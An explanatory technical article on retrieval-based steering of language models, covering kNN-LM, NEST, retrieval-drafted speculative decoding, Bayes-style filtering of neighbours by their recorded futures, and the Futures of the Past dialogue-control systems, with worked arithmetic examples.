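# Steering language models with nearest-neighbour retrieval: choosing outputs by the futures that followed similar contexts

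## Looking up similar contexts to predict the next word

Nearest-neighbour retrieval changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A program searches a large collection of past texts or conversations for the moments most like the present one, and uses what followed them to influence the model's output. If a shop has records of many chats that ended in a sale, the program can look up what the shop's staff wrote at similar points in those chats and push the model towards replies of that kind. The simplest form of the technique predicts the next word of a text, and later forms reuse much of its method.

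### From scores to words

A language model takes in a context, meaning the text or conversation so far, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words, but in English most tokens are close to words.) The probabilities start out as raw scores called logits, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

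$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

Here $u_w$ is the logit of word $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

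The next step, called decoding, picks a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the probability on the most likely words. At 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. The model then adds the chosen word to the context and repeats the computation to predict the next one. Changing the probabilities slightly at one step can therefore alter the context for every later step, which is why next-word probabilities might matter to anyone who wants to steer a model.

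### Contexts as points in a space

On the way to the logits, the model converts the context into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. One can think of the vector as the coordinates of a point, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of three. The useful property of these points is that contexts which resemble each other tend to land close together. The usual measure of closeness is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between two vectors, coordinate by coordinate:

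$$d(a, b) = \sum_j (a_j - b_j)^2$$

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) based their method on the guess that language models may be better at recognising similar contexts, through these vectors, than at predicting the next word. People can find the first task easier too. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same next words, even if they can't name a Dickens novel. If the guess is right, a model's predictions could be improved by finding a similar past context and looking up the word that followed it.

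The idea of predicting the next word from similar contexts had forerunners in cache models, which Kuhn introduced in 1988. These models raise the probability of words that have already occurred in the same document. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) added matching by context vector. *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the cache to cover everything the model had processed so far.

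### Building the kNN-LM

Khandelwal and colleagues called their system the kNN-LM, a language model whose next-word probabilities are a mixture of its own and those of its $k$ nearest neighbours. It needs a datastore: a searchable collection of contexts, each paired with what followed it. To make one, the model reads through a body of text once. At every position $i$ the program saves the vector $f(c_i)$ for the context up to that point, together with the word $w_i$ that actually came next:

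$$\mathcal{D} = \{(f(c_1), w_1), (f(c_2), w_2), \dots\}$$

A hundred million words of text thus give about a hundred million entries. The model's weights stay as they were.

When the model meets a new context $x$, the program computes $f(x)$ in the same way and searches the datastore for the $k$ stored vectors closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used $k = 1024$. Each of these neighbours brings along one word, its own continuation, and counts for more the closer it lies. Its weight is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the present context, so the weight falls off steeply as the distance grows. Writing $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of neighbours, the probability they jointly give to a word $y$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours whose next word was $y$:

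$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{(h,\,w) \in \mathcal{N},\; w = y} e^{-d(h,\, f(x))}}{\sum_{(h,\,w) \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(h,\, f(x))}}$$

The last step mixes this with the model's own distribution, using a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the neighbours count:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda \, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "For the interview he bought a new" and the search returns three neighbours. Two of them continued with "shirt", at distances 1.0 and 2.0, and one with "coat", at distance 1.1. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.333. "Shirt" holds 0.503 of a total of 0.836, so the neighbours give it a probability of 0.60. If the model by itself gives "shirt" 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixture is

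$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.225.$$

Suppose the model also gave "car" a probability of 0.20, twice that of "shirt". No neighbour continued with "car", so its mixed probability is $0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.15$. "Shirt" now has the higher probability, so greedy decoding would choose it over "car".

One real example in the 2019 paper is a passage about a New Zealand rugby team's tour that breaks off after the words "a significant impact on the". The correct next word was "development", to which the model alone gave a probability of 0.124. The closest stored context came from another passage about the same team. It also continued with "development", and it received 0.998 of the neighbours' weight. Other stored contexts ended in "impact on the" too, with next words such as "district" and "game", but they were much further away and received almost no weight, so the search matched more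 than the last three words. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the mixed probability of "development" is about 0.34.

The neighbours do well on their own, but their predictions are mixed with the model's mainly because they cover so few words. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that typically only two or three tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,257, get any probability from the neighbours. If the true next word is not among them, its probability from the neighbours is zero. The model's share of the mixture keeps every word possible.

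### Searching a hundred million vectors

Comparing a query with every stored vector gives exact results but is far too slow to do for each word of a text. Practical systems therefore use approximate search, which usually finds most of the true neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues used Faiss, an open-source search library that Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe at length in *The Faiss library*. In the 2019 experiments, Faiss sorted the stored vectors into 4,096 clusters beforehand and searched only the 32 whose centres were nearest to the query. It also compressed each vector of 1,024 numbers to 64 bytes, compared with 2,048 bytes at the usual 16-bit precision.

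The lookup is slow and requires a lot of storage. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) measured a model of this kind at 3,847 tokens per second without retrieval and 277 with it. The uncompressed datastore took up 200 gigabytes, although the text it was built from would fit on a memory stick. Reading the full vectors from disk to calculate exact distances reduced the speed to less than one token per second.

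The evidence on whether the approximation hurts predictions is mixed. Khandelwal and colleagues got better predictions when they recomputed distances from the full-precision vectors. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) reports that approximate search did better than exact search in its experiments, and suggests that the imprecision may keep the system from relying too heavily on particular stored examples.

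### What the 2019 experiments found

The standard score for next-word prediction is perplexity. Take the probability that the model assigns to a whole test text of $n$ words, and correct for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. Scores are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, so comparisons between experiments are often not meaningful.

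Khandelwal and colleagues started from a model that other researchers had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words from Wikipedia. The model had 247 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Adding the lookup lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time, even though the datastore contained only the text on which the model had been trained.

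Khandelwal and colleagues proposed that a datastore can memorise specific examples without harming the model's ability to represent similar contexts similarly. To test this, they trained a second model until it had memorised the whole training set in its weights. Mixing that model with the original improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. Xu and colleagues found that part of the gain doesn't require a datastore. The lookup uses vectors from a different point in the network than the model's output layer does, so the mixture combines two representations of the same context. When they replaced the datastore with a small additional output layer trained on those vectors, they recovered roughly half of the improvement.

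That objection has much less force against the experiment that matters more for steering, in which a model trained on about 2.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia was tested on a collection of books. Without retrieval, the model did badly, with a perplexity of 34.84. Adding a datastore built from other books in the collection lowered perplexity to 20.47 without changing the model's weights. A model trained on the books from the start reached 11.89, so retrieval closed more than half of the gap. A later study by He and colleagues found a far larger drop when a model trained on news was tested on legal text. Its perplexity fell from 106.25 to 12.32 with a datastore of 19 million legal tokens.

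### Why a different datastore might mean different behaviour

In the books experiment, the same model weights produced both scores. The drop from 34.84 to 20.47 came from the stored text and the weight given to it in the prediction. These moved the next-word distribution towards the way books are written. Words are chosen from this distribution during decoding, so in principle the same change should show in what the model writes. Khandelwal and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that a single model could serve several domains, with a datastore for each. But the formulas don't require the stored text to be a representative sample of any domain. Somebody could fill a datastore with only the kind of text they wanted the model to imitate, and later swap it for another.

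This suggests as much but does not demonstrate it. Perplexity scores a model on text that people have already written, and researchers disagree about whether the lookup improves text that the model writes itself. The improvement is also an average over very uneven effects. He and colleagues compared the two distributions word by word on WikiText-103 and found that the neighbours made the correct word less likely 61% of the time, though the gains at the remaining positions were large enough to outweigh this. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that retrieval helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, but *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse for rare words. The neighbours did worse than the model on words that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, mainly because the search seldom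 retrieved the right word. If that holds generally, storing a handful of examples of a wanted word will often not make the word more likely.

Lookup can still help with rare words on some tests, though. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) asked models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On relative clauses built from rare words, lookup raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 41% to 70%. Most of the gain came from examples that shared the sentence's structure, while examples similar only in meaning helped little. The two results are compatible because judging a construction is a different task from predicting a particular rare word.

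Classification results give some evidence, beyond perplexity, that the choice of datastore changes what a model does. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) used retrieval to classify texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews. The plain kNN-LM raised average accuracy only from 56.2% to 56.6%, because the neighbours often gave no probability to any of the words that stood for the answers. After the researchers counted synonyms as answers and corrected for words that were likely regardless of the input, a datastore of text from the right domain did about as well as further training on the same text. On customer reviews, 6 million tokens of relevant text helped more than 465 million tokens of mixed text. For steering, the datastore's content may matter more than its size.

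### What "without additional training" covers

The kNN-LM works on a frozen model, meaning that the method never changes the model's weights. This still attracts researchers. *The COUNT* (2026), which describes a different method based on counting word sequences, lists adaptation to new domains without training among the advantages of retrieval.

The method still takes preparation. Somebody must collect suitable text, run the model over all of it, and store and index the result. They must also choose settings, including the number of neighbours, the layer that supplies the vectors, often a temperature for the neighbours' distribution, and, most importantly, $\lambda$. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on validation text. The best value was 0.25 when the datastore held the model's own training data and 0.65 when it held text from a new domain. They needed sample text from the new domain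 to find that the neighbours should get more weight than the model.

Some later systems add a training step to gain speed. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a compact network to imitate the neighbours' distribution, which removes the need for the datastore and the search. The large model's weights stay fixed, but changes to the stored text affect the output only after the small network is retrained.

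## From better prediction to a chosen future

If a shop filled a kNN-LM's datastore with its chat logs, the model's replies would probably drift towards the way the staff write, including in chats that didn't lead to a sale. Each entry holds only a context and the single word that came next, so the formulas can't separate a chat that ended in a purchase from one in which the customer gave up. They estimate what usually followed contexts like the present one. Steering requires an estimate of what people did in such contexts when the desired future came about. A desired future is any condition that a later part of the text, conversation or task should meet, such as a sale or a solved problem.

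In *Long-term Control for Dialogue Generation*, Ramakrishnan, Narangodage and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier nearest-neighbour methods condition on retrieved text "for uncontrolled generation", whereas they wanted to control a conversation. They aimed to make given words appear at some point in one speaker's later replies. In their example, a shop's agent asks a customer which item they want to return. A simulated customer could naturally answer with trousers or gloves, but if the wanted word is "shirt", only some past answers are useful. To find those, the program needs a third piece of information in every record, which is how the conversation continued.

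### What other kinds of retrieval change

Most retrieval systems for language models lack that third piece. Some of them still change the output a great deal, so a change in output is not by itself evidence of control.

The most familiar kind is document retrieval, in which a program searches for passages relevant to a question and places them in the prompt. This shifts the next-word probabilities towards whatever the passages support. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, measured the effect on Llama-2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised a factual accuracy score for biographies from 34.2 to 52.9, but it made answers worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues think the answers followed retrieved passages on subjects such as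 astrology and myths, which the search had selected for their relevance.

The kNN-LM moves the probabilities towards words that followed similar contexts in the stored text. NEST, the system that Li and colleagues built, extends this to whole phrases. It mixes the two distributions as the kNN-LM does, but resets the mixing weight at every step, so that the neighbours count for more when the closest one is much closer than the furthest. After choosing a word from the mixture, it can also propose the words that came after it in the source. NEST then checks the copied words in order. If $p_M$ is the mixed distribution, it accepts a word $w$ with probability

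$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_M(w)}{\gamma \, \max_v p_M(v)}\right)$$

In the main experiments $\gamma$ was 0.05, so a copied word passed automatically if it was at least a twentieth as likely as the most likely word. NEST made the 70B model 1.8 times faster and raised its biography score from 34.2 to 41.6. Depending on the model and the task, between a third and nearly all of the output came straight from the stored text. NEST therefore changes the output a lot, but the change is towards Wikipedia's wording, regardless of what that wording leads to.

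NEST's checking step is based on speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a fast drafter propose the next several tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. Let $q(x)$ be the drafter's probability for a token and $p(x)$ the large model's. The standard rule accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, the program draws a replacement from the tokens for which $p(x)$ exceeds $q(x)$, with probability proportional to the difference. Suppose the large model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, while the drafter gives each 0.5. The rule accepts every A and 40% of the Bs, and replaces the rejected Bs, 30% of all cases, with As. A therefore comes out 80% of the time, the same as without the drafter.

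Gritta, Xue and Lampouras (2025), in *DReSD*, used nearest-neighbour search as the drafter. Their system finds stored contexts similar to the present one, proposes the tokens that followed them, and keeps only those that exactly match what the large model would have produced. On coding prompts it ran 4.64 times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, compared with 2.85 times for an earlier system that matched exact strings. The retrieved text changes only the speed of the answer, so filling the datastore with successful sales chats would not make the model better at selling. Drafting also works best with text that already agrees with the model, which is of little use for changing its behaviour. On coding prompts, Gritta and colleagues got about 70% higher acceptance rates from a datastore of the model's own past answers than from a larger one of ChatGPT's.

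*Draft Less, Retrieve More* (2026) proves the same guarantee for a system that combines retrieved and model-made drafts. The guarantee fails if a system relaxes the check. *When, What, and How* (2025) checks model-made drafts strictly but retrieved ones loosely, on the grounds that strict checking discards sensible text over small differences in wording. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the distributions that relaxed rules sample from. One common rule samples from $\lambda p(x) + (1-\lambda) q(x)$, a mixture of the same form as the kNN-LM's. Another kind of rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 6.67 points on hard competition problems. The drafts in those experiments came from small models, so the figures may not apply to retrieved text. Still, loose checking of retrieved drafts can shift the output towards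 the datastore even when it is used only for speed.

### Filtering neighbours by their futures

If each record also stores the future that followed its context, the lookup can favour outputs that led to a chosen future. The derivation below needs only weighted counting. It is not taken from any of these papers, though some of them contain similar derivations.

Let the neighbours of a context $x$ have weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. Neighbour $i$ continued with $y_i$, which may be a word, a whole reply or an action, and after that came a future $f_i$. Let $F$ be the set of futures that count as desired. Without any filter, the neighbours give $y$ the probability

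$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} w_i$$

Now discard every neighbour whose future lies outside $F$, and rescale the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid x, F) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y,\ f_i \in F} w_i}{\sum_{i:\, f_i \in F} w_i}$$

The denominator is the share of all neighbours that reached $F$, or $p(F \mid x)$. The numerator is the share that both continued with $y$ and reached $F$. That equals the share that continued with $y$, multiplied by the fraction of those that went on to reach $F$. So

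$$p(y \mid x, F) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(F \mid x, y)}{p(F \mid x)}$$

Filtering the neighbours by whether they reached $F$ applies Bayes' rule within them. It raises the probability of continuations that reached $F$ more often than the neighbours did overall and lowers it for those that reached $F$ less often. If every continuation reached $F$ equally often, the probabilities stay the same.

Take eight neighbours of equal weight. Five began with reply A, and one of those five reached $F$. Three began with reply B, and all three reached $F$. Before filtering, A has a probability of 5/8, or 0.625. Its success rate is 1/5, while half of all the neighbours succeeded, so filtering gives

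$$p(A \mid x, F) = 0.625 \times \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.25$$

and B rises from 0.375 to 0.75. One can check this by looking at the four successful neighbours, of which one began with A and three with B.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the same identity for a trained system. They study programs that learn from recorded runs to predict which action a person or machine took, given the run's total reward. To choose an action, the program assumes that the total reward will be high. With unlimited data, it copies the recorded behaviour, reweighted by how often each action preceded that reward. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, use the rule with a trained classifier in place of the neighbour counts.

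### Applying the estimate to a frozen model

The filtered neighbours could replace the model's prediction altogether, but then the model would contribute nothing except the search vectors. A frozen model has its own probabilities for A and B, and these carry knowledge that eight records lack. One option is to keep them and take only the success rates from the neighbours:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\; p(F \mid x, y)$$

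Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Multiplying by the success rates gives $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for A and $0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$ for B. After rescaling, A has about 0.44 and B about 0.56, so greedy decoding would now choose B.

The kNN-LM combines them with a weighted average, which gives a different result. With a weight of 0.25 on the filtered neighbours, A gets $0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8$, or about 0.66, and remains the most likely reply. A weighted average also brings in the habits of whoever wrote the records, since it raises any reply that was more common among the successes than in the model's own predictions. Multiplication uses only each reply's success rate from the records, not how common the reply was.

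Multiplying by the neighbours' success rates assumes that those rates also hold for the model. They were measured on people who sent a reply and then continued the conversation themselves, so a model that sends the same reply but handles the next turn badly may get a different result. A reply may also have accompanied success without causing it.

### Three places to intervene

The derivation leaves a designer three choices. One is which records are eligible. The filter above decides this with a yes-or-no test on each record's future, but the test can also use a label. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023), a system built to reduce toxic output, has two datastores. One holds comments that at least half of the human annotators marked as toxic, and the other holds comments that none of them did. Each label applies to a whole comment, so every context within the comment is labelled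 by how the comment turned out.

Another choice is how much each eligible record counts. The kNN-LM weights records by distance alone, but a chat that ended in a large sale could count for more than one that ended in a small sale. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each recorded action by its return, the total reward that followed it, with later rewards discounted. It then takes the average return of the neighbours in which a given action was taken and subtracts the average over all the neighbours. The difference estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it does than average in the same situation.

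The designer must also decide how the records act on the output. The simplest method that Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried sends a retrieved reply as it stands. Other systems adjust the model's scores. Goodtriever multiplies the model's probability for a word by a power of the ratio between the two datastores' probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p^{+}(y \mid x)}{p^{-}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

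Here $p^{+}$ comes from the non-toxic comments, $p^{-}$ from the toxic ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If both came from one pool of neighbours, this ratio would be proportional to the odds of reaching $F$ after $y$, which increase with the success rate. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a multiple $\beta$ of the advantage to each action's logit. The multiplication rule also adds to logits, since multiplying a probability by $p(F \mid x, y)$ adds $\log p(F \mid x, y)$ to its logit. In the eight-neighbour case, with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, A's advantage is −0.3 and B's is 0.5. A $\beta$ of 2 then gives A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.55, almost the same as before.

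### When similar and successful records differ

Ideally, the search would return contexts that closely resemble the present one and also ended well. If the datastore holds few of these, the order of searching and filtering matters. Searching first and then filtering out the failures leaves only records similar to the present context, but perhaps just one or two of them. Filtering first and searching only the successes always returns $k$ records, but some may come from quite different situations.

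Filtering first also makes it impossible to calculate success rates from the datastore, because a datastore without failures can only show what was common among successes. If the staff open every chat with "How can I help?", that greeting will be common among the chats that led to sales. It will be just as common among the others, but the datastore can't show this because those chats were filtered out.

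Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, tested the trade-off directly. Their system helps a frozen model with tasks such as coding by placing records of earlier attempts in its prompt. It shortlists records that are similar enough to the task, then ranks them by a weighted sum of similarity and utility. Utility is a running estimate of the reward that followed when the system used that record. Of the five weightings they tried, equal weights did best. Performance levelled off when they used similarity alone, because some similar records didn't help. As they shifted all the weight to utility, results became erratic and the chosen records became less relevant to the task. *MemQ* (2026) also limits distance first, then makes a weighted choice.

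This experiment doesn't establish that equal weights are best in general. The right balance presumably depends on how dense the datastore is and how noisy the rewards are. About 12% of the records with the highest utility were failed attempts, apparently because a near miss can contain a useful lesson. A strict filter on $F$ would have removed them. Keeping them makes sense for a model that can read a record and learn from the mistakes in it, but a system that copies the retrieved reply would copy the mistakes too.

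### When no neighbour reached the goal

If none of the neighbours reached $F$, then $p(F \mid x)$ is zero and the filtering formula divides zero by zero. The version for a frozen model also fails, because it multiplies every option by zero. If the model proposes a reply that no neighbour tried, that reply has no success rate, and treating the rate as zero would rule out anything new.

Thin evidence is harder to notice. In the example, B's perfect record rests on three conversations. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each reply's count, which lowers B's rate to 4/5 and raises A's to 2/7. Applied to the same frozen model, these rates give A about 0.59 and B 0.41, so the choice switches back to A. With so few records, the decision depends as much on the choice of correction as on the evidence.

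Existing systems deal with missing evidence in different ways:

- If no record passes MemRL's similarity threshold, the frozen model works alone.
- *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a system that chooses among ways of using its memory. When the average similarity of the neighbours is too low, it ignores them and uses the policy that has worked best overall.
- *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* sometimes gives an untried action a bonus, which shrinks as the number of neighbours grows, and otherwise sets its value to zero.
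- Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose the future with the most wanted words, so the program can always return something, even if the best future contains few of them.

The first two of these address a lack of similar records, not a lack of successful ones. If a context has a thousand close neighbours that all failed, a similarity threshold would still let them all through. Graded outcomes help here because the program can still choose the least bad failure.

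No fallback can help when the data contains no successes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for their trained systems requires the target reward to have some minimum probability in the data, and it weakens as that probability shrinks. It also requires actions whose results are nearly certain. In one of their examples, the number of recorded runs needed to improve on the recorded behaviour grows roughly as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so 20 steps would require about ten billion runs. Methods that learn from individual steps can avoid this by piecing together good stretches of different runs. A lookup that filters whole conversations by their final outcome cannot do this, so it seems best suited to goals that people already reach fairly often.

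### What to retrieve, and what remains in dispute

The identity holds whether $y$ is a word or a whole reply, and researchers disagree about which kind of record is most useful. Ramakrishnan and colleagues retrieve whole replies, which are fluent because people wrote them but may not fit the present conversation. Goodtriever works one word at a time from labelled text, so the model keeps more control over the sentence. Li, Lin and colleagues store actions with their returns, which suits tasks where a program can measure success. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrieves steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. It groups the activations from examples with a trait into two to six clusters, does the same for examples without the trait, pairs the clusters up, and derives a direction from each pair. For a new input, one version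 of the method uses the direction that belongs to the nearest cluster. This version has a datastore only in a loose sense, since it searches a handful of averages and no recorded futures.

The earlier doubt about whether retrieval improves generated text applies whichever records a system uses. The NEST paper cites earlier work in which the kNN-LM made generated text worse, but in the paper's own test on Wikipedia articles, the kNN-LM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for resemblance to human text from 58.8 to 82.5.

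Imitating past successes may not bring about new ones. Staff may write "Shall I wrap it for you?" mostly to customers who have already decided to buy, and the filter would then favour that reply for everyone.

The remaining dispute is over when a memory of this kind works better than prompting or training the model. In the tests by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, listing nine wanted words in the prompt got 23% of them into simulated conversations, while using retrieved replies got 82% of them in, though human raters slightly preferred the prompted conversations. Models follow written instructions far better than they did in 2022, so the gap may now be much smaller.

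## Choosing a reply by how similar conversations continued

The most direct way to use recorded futures is to find a past conversation that went where the present one should go, and reuse what the speaker said next. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built two systems this way and called the approach Futures of the Past, or FOP. They call the words they want the speaker to use control words, and accept them in any order. In the experiments, the steered speaker was the customer, because one intended use was a simulated customer for service agents to practise with. The control words would help determine what kind of customer the agents faced.

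### The case for consulting the record

Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with five control words: "shirt", "refund", "credit", "oversized" and "please". A method that tries to use them as soon as possible might have the customer open with "I want a shirt today with credit please", which contains three of the five. But the agent takes this for an order and asks about brand, size and address. A few turns later the customer has bought a shirt without mentioning "refund" or "oversized", and now has little reason to use either word. In the conversation Ramakrishnan and colleagues would prefer, the customer starts by asking for a refund, then uses the remaining words when the agent asks what the item was, what was wrong with it and how the customer paid.

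A program that controls only the customer's side of a conversation can influence the agent only through the customer's replies. To get the agent to ask about the fit of a shirt, it has to choose replies that tend to lead to that question, so it needs some estimate of how agents respond.

One way to get such an estimate is to simulate the rest of the conversation many times, with each simulation called a roll-out, and choose the reply that leads to the most control words. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rejected this as requiring too much computation and unlikely to work for rich and varied conversations, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with their length. With ten plausible replies per turn, there are ten billion possible conversations after ten turns.

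Recorded conversations are a shortcut because customers have already used these words while getting something done. A record in which a customer said "oversized" contains the word, the point in the conversation where it fitted, and the agent's question that prompted it. The record contains what a real agent did, whereas a roll-out depends on a model's guess at how agents respond. This seems the strongest part of the case for using records, since it would hold even if simulation took much less compute.

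### FOP-retrieval

The simpler of the two systems sends a recorded reply unchanged. To prepare the datastore, the program cuts each recorded conversation just before every turn of the speaker it will control. Each cut pairs everything said before it (the past) with everything said after it (the future). A conversation with ten customer replies gives ten pairs if the customer is the controlled speaker. The language model turns each past into a vector, and the program stores the vector with the matching future.

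During a new conversation, the program encodes the context $x$ in the same way and uses Faiss to find the $k$ most similar pasts. It then counts how many of the control words $W$ occur in each of their futures and takes the future with the most:

$$f^* = \underset{f \,\in\, \text{kNN}(x)}{\arg\max}\ \text{count}(f, W)$$

It sends the first reply in $f^*$. This is a graded version of filtering neighbours by their futures. Similarity only determines which records are shortlisted, so the twentieth-nearest record can beat the nearest if its future contains one more control word.

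Suppose that the agent has just said "Hi! How may I help you?" and the search returns three invented records:

| Customer's next reply in the record | Control words in that reply | Control words in the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to buy a shirt, please." | shirt, please | shirt, please, credit |
| "Hello, I need to send something back." | none | refund, shirt, oversized, credit |
| "Can you check on my order?" | none | please |

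FOP-retrieval chooses "Hello, I need to send something back" because four control words came up later in that conversation, even though the reply itself contains none. A program that looked only at the next reply would choose the one about the purchase. FOP-retrieval can't control what the agent says, so it searches again at every turn with the longer context. If the agent asks what the item was, the search may find a customer who answered "It's a Nike shirt I bought a week ago." If the agent asks for an account number instead, the search looks for conversations in which that happened.

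The formula counts control words in both speakers' turns in the future $f$, so a record can earn credit for words the agent said, although the goal concerns only the customer. It also uses the full list $W$ at every turn, including words the customer has already used. This may partly explain why the customer says some form of "try" in five out of eight replies in a sample conversation about a rejected credit card.

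### FOP-guided and a misprinted formula

FOP-retrieval can only send what somebody has already written. FOP-guided takes the retrieved reply as a reference and pushes the model towards similar wording, which leaves the model some room to adapt it. The mechanism is one that Pascual, Egressy and colleagues introduced in *Directed Beam Search* (2020) to get a list of words into a single passage. It uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point away from each other. Before the model picks its next word, the program adds a bonus to the logit $l_i$ of every word $t_i$ in the vocabulary. The bonus depends on how closely $t_i$ resembles a reference word $w_j$. Ramakrishnan and colleagues print the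 rule like this:

$$l'_i = l_i + \lambda \cdot \min\big(0,\ \cos(\gamma(t_i), \gamma(w_j))\big)^2$$

Here $\gamma$ looks up a word's GloVe vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus (it is unrelated to the kNN-LM's mixing weight). The rule can't be right as printed. Taking the minimum of zero and the cosine turns every positive cosine into zero, so words that resemble the reference word get no bonus. Squaring makes negative cosines positive, so words whose vectors point away from the reference word's do get a bonus. If the reference word is "shirt" and $\lambda$ is 15, "shirt" itself gains nothing, while a word with a cosine of −0.2 gains 0.6.

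The formula in *Directed Beam Search* has the same "min", but the text around it describes something else. Pascual and colleagues write that they clip the cosine to between 0 and 1, to avoid discouraging unrelated words, and then square it to sharpen the contrast between close matches and the rest. That calls for a maximum. In their follow-up, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, print $\max(0, \cos)$, without the square, and explain that they count only positive similarities. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore seem to have copied a misprint, and the intended rule is almost certainly

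$$l'_i = l_i + \lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\ \cos(\gamma(t_i), \gamma(w_j))\big)^2$$

With this version "shirt" gains 15, and a related word with a cosine of 0.6, perhaps "jacket", gains $15 \times 0.36 = 5.4$.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first applied the bonus to one reference word at a time, but found that the model sometimes never got past the first word of the retrieved reply. They replaced the single word with a sliding window of four, in which each position gets half the bonus of the one before it. If the reference reply is "It's a Nike shirt I bought a week ago", the window starts on "It's a Nike shirt". With $\lambda$ at 15, and assuming the first position gets the full bonus, the exact words gain 15, 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875. Once the model has written any of the four, the window moves up to that point in the sentence. The model can therefore skip a word that doesn't fit, but the larger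 bonuses on earlier words usually favour taking them in order.

Adding 15 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against an unboosted word by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. That is hard to reconcile with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' description of the method as gently nudging the conversation, although the last word in the window gets a factor of 6.5, which is closer to a nudge. The model sometimes overrides the bonus where a word would be badly out of place.

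Finally, the program generates ten replies in this way and sends the one with the most control words. If several tie, it sends the one to which the model assigns the lowest loss, meaning the highest probability. This ranking fits poorly with the retrieval step, which can favour a reply with no control words, such as "Hello, I need to send something back", because of what may come later in the conversation. The ranking counts only the control words in the reply itself.

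### The methods it competed with

Directed Beam Search applies the same bonus to the control words themselves, one at a time, in the order given. It writes several candidate passages in parallel, a few words at a time, and keeps those that score best for fluency and for containing the current word once. Pascual and colleagues tested it on 50 sets of five common words, with GPT-2 Large continuing from "It is". It included 86% of the words within 90 tokens at the best bonus strength they tried, and up to 93% with other settings that made the text somewhat less fluent. The results can be strange, as in the passage for "enemy", "speed", "meet", "colony" and "mouth", which ends with "A mouthful of spit echoed around the room."

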